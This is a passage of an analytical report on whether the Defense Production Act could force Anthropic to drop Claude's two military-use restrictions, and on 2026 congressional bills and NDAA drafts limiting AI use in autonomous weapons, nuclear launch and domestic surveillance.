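Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without its two restrictions, so no court has ruled on whether he could. Lin mentioned the threat only as evidence about motive and, like Amodei, found it inconsistent with treating the company as a security risk.

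Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Typically, he would use it to order an engine manufacturer to supply the Air Force before an airline. If Anthropic had too little computing capacity to serve all its customers, an order to serve the military first would be similar.

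Hegseth wanted different contract terms, not faster delivery. To defend such an order, the department could cite the phrase "upon such conditions" and argue that it already had the model and only needed Anthropic to remove two clauses. Anthropic could reply that Congress let the president require companies to accept orders so that defence work would get priority, and that its dispute with Hegseth was not about priority.

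Anthropic could also cite the Commerce Department's regulations under the act, which generally allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic includes a usage policy in its contracts, and every version for the Pentagon contained the two bans. But it had loosened other parts of that policy for government customers, so the government could argue that the terms were negotiable. Commerce can also direct otherwise under the regulations, so they are a less secure defence than the statute.

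An order to change Claude itself would be harder to justify. The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a version of Claude retrained to accept requests it now refuses would arguably be a new product. Anthropic would also have to train that version, and the department would have to test it. The department could argue that the act also covers services and that Anthropic already customises models for national security customers. That argument is more plausible for a small adjustment than for removing most of the model's safety training.

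Anthropic might also argue that an order to retrain Claude would violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejects. Lin's judgment would help only a little, because it protects what Anthropic said about its limits. She did not decide whether a developer's choices about how a model behaves are protected speech.

On 27 February, Trump separately threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, but he did not name a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Trump would similarly have needed a legal basis to force Anthropic to keep working. No court considered the question, because Anthropic had already offered to help the department move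 to another vendor.

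## Proposals in Congress to set the limits by statute

The courts have considered how far the government may punish a vendor for limiting the use of its AI, but not whether the military should be free to use AI in the two ways Anthropic refused. Congress could decide that, and both sides' positions allow for it. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause commits the department to obey whatever Congress enacts, and Amodei complained that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI.

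Democratic senators introduced five bills on the subject between March and June 2026. Their best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill and one of the few that Congress treats as essential to pass.

### Five bills and two defence drafts

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. Her office says the bill would require a human to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons, bar the military from using AI to spy on Americans, and require a human to control any nuclear launch. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she told officials at a hearing, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. The Pentagon replied that it already complied with the limits she wanted. If so, her bill would require little change from the Pentagon,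 and no vendor would get a special exception.

Kirsten Gillibrand of New York went further on 2 June, proposing to ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching them, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Her bill would also have prohibited mass domestic surveillance and "offensive" fully autonomous weapons. Michael had refused to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons in his talks with Amodei, so the word "offensive" would probably have been contested. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that she had no cosponsors and planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments to the defence act.

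Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a missile that identifies tanks by itself could count even if an operator chooses which one to hit. Directive 3000.09 counts only weapons that both select and engage targets. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) focuses on the operator, who must understand the weapon's situation and be able to supervise or stop it.

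Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the most influential bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted much of it, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill, into the committee's draft of the defence act, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

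The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. That vote covered the whole defence bill, so it is weak evidence of support for the AI limits. On 14 July a motion to move towards debating the bill won 50–46 in the full Senate, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026)). By mid-October the House had passed its own version, but the only Senate version was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026)).

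A draft dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies text the two chambers have negotiated. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the earlier AI provisions.

| Measure | Main limits | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | Human authorisation of autonomous lethal strikes and nuclear launch; no AI spying on Americans | Introduced in March |
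| Gillibrand's bill | No AI nuclear targeting or launch, mass domestic surveillance or offensive fully autonomous weapons | Introduced 2 June |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Reviews and testing; limits on lethal force, surveillance and nuclear launch | Largely adopted in the Senate committee's draft |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Similar to Coons and Reed, plus "ultimate human responsibility" | Approved in committee 18–9; blocked on the floor 50–46 in July |
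| House defence bill | The department must rewrite its own policy | Passed the House |

### Purchased phone locations

Coons and Reed would prohibit the secretary from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual warrant based on probable cause. They would also prohibit collecting or analyzing information about those people where the Constitution does not permit it, "regardless of the origin of the data used". But the clause exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

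The prohibition seems to apply to the earlier example of a defence office that buys phone locations to profile protesters, because the office has no warrants and the words about the data's origin suggest that paying a broker makes no difference. But the department considers such purchases lawful. Its lawyers could argue that the search falls within the exception, much as they could rely on "consistent with applicable laws" in OpenAI's contract.

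But if the exception covers everything that is already lawful, the warrant requirement adds nothing, so a court might limit the exception to surveillance that a particular statute authorises, such as collection under FISA. Congress would then have banned the search that Anthropic refused to support, and Anthropic could have signed the "any lawful use" clause without giving up its limit. If the department's reading prevailed, the two sides would have had the same disagreement about a statute instead of a contract.

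Congress could prevent this by listing the statutes that count as exceptions, but the Senate committee doesn't seem to have done so. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's draft as a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the country, but Liang finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

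### Weapons that attack without a further human decision

The Coons–Reed bill forbids autonomous weapons to use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Directive 3000.09 uses but does not define. The bill defines two levels, but they classify weapons by how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 2 weapon, for example, poses a moderate to high risk to human life, and the definition does not specify what a person must do before the weapon attacks. The department could still argue that a commander's decision to launch the weapon is enough.

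Other parts of the bill are stricter. Personnel must "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons in use, and operators must be able to shut down a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. The secretary could exempt a weapon from continuous monitoring only after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would then have to notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days, and any one committee could block the exemption by objecting.

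The bill's standard comes close to the reliability test missing from Anthropic's position. A memo about the bill, quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), described human oversight and manual override lasting "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill sensibly compares the weapon with its supervised alternatives instead of using a fixed error rate, since error rates vary with the setting.

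The bill would also have resolved Michael's question about incoming hypersonic missiles. Its review process exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, so a commander would not need to call a vendor or wait for Congress.

The committees' power to block an exemption may not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, and a committee has a weaker claim to that power than a full chamber. The department might still respect an objection because the committees influence its budget.

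The choice of reviewer is another weakness. The Coons–Reed bill replaces the directive's three approving officials with one, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, currently Michael. The under secretary must consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon is fielded. Each approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". The bill separately requires testing after changes, but someone would still have to decide whether a weapon with a newer language model is a variant or needs its own review.

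Even so, Michael's Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the testing rules once they were in a statute.

### Target selection in the House bill

The House Armed Services Committee's draft would tell the department to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, which neither Anthropic's red line nor the directive's senior review covers. The military used Claude for this kind of work in Iran. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change". The new policy would also need procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force, which could help investigators after a mistaken strike such as the one at Minab.

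But under the House draft, the department would write the policy itself, within a year of the bill becoming law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* criticises the House draft for failing to strengthen requirements for human control. The House draft would not have resolved the dispute with Anthropic, because the department could meet the deadline with a permissive policy and later loosen it further.

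### Proposals about vendors' power

Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped federal agencies from blacklisting a company for declining to deploy a high-risk technology. It would not have settled which uses are permitted. The amendment failed in committee by 16 votes to 25, along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

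Other provisions would strengthen the department's position. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* lists a rule requiring contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, which the military may need to repair its equipment. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* describes a defence bill provision that reserves missile defence for federal employees and the armed forces. The provision seems to be a response to companies that wanted to own the system and license it to the Pentagon, which raised fears that a contractor could shut it off.

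These provisions address the strongest part of the authority argument, that a vendor should not be able to interrupt an operation, without forcing companies to accept every lawful use. Tech Policy Press points out that the missile defence provision does not cover similar subscription arrangements for surveillance and targeting, such as Maven.

### Wartime flexibility, delay and secrecy

A statutory limit could be too rigid in wartime, because Congress cannot foresee every weapon or emergency. The Coons–Reed bill allows some flexibility by letting the under secretary waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The bill calls this waiver temporary, but the waiver can last "longer than one year" and has no maximum length. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's existing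 waiver for urgent military need, so commanders could not be sure whether it would still apply.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. That would help if the rules fell out of date, but Congress might also fail to renew good ones, as it failed to renew Section 702 in June. Unlike the lapse of a surveillance power, which reduces agencies' authority, the lapse of a limit would give the department more freedom, so a deadlocked Congress would favour the department.

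Congress also works more slowly than AI developers. Under the previous year's defence act, the department has until June 2027 to develop a framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to finish assessing the major ones. Companies will have replaced many of those models by then. This turnover is a serious problem for rules about reliability but a smaller one for limits on surveillance, which do not depend on how capable the model is.

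Secrecy makes any rule harder to enforce. Since the last defence act, the department has had to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues want further notices when a waiver runs longer than expected. The committees could then ask questions that a vendor without access to classified work could not, but the public would still depend on the committees to reveal a problem.

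The Senate committee's draft would create better evidence by requiring weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets, and by setting up a repository for failures and near misses. It would also put the department's operational testing office in charge of ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make the task much harder. One expert told Small Wars Journal that without accountability mechanisms the measure might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

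### How a statute differs from a contract

Anthropic's contract covered only Claude. A statute would bind the department whichever vendor it used, including when it bought a model through Palantir or ran a free one on its own servers. It would also change the meaning of "any lawful use" in every existing agreement, without separate negotiations with each company. A vendor could still refuse to sell, but would have less reason to demand its own limits.

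The public can read a statute, whereas the government redacted whole sections of OpenAI's agreement. The Senate committee debated its draft in closed session, though, so voters can see the exception for lawful surveillance but may never learn why senators wanted it. The department's lawyers would still be the first to interpret a statute, as they are with a contract, and might keep their interpretation secret.

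A statute is harder to change than a contract, which the two parties can amend within days. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. This makes it harder for a new defence secretary, or a vendor that wants to please its customer, to remove a good limit, but it also makes bad drafting harder to correct. If the Coons–Reed surveillance clause became law as written and a court accepted the department's reading of it, closing the gap would take another act of Congress.
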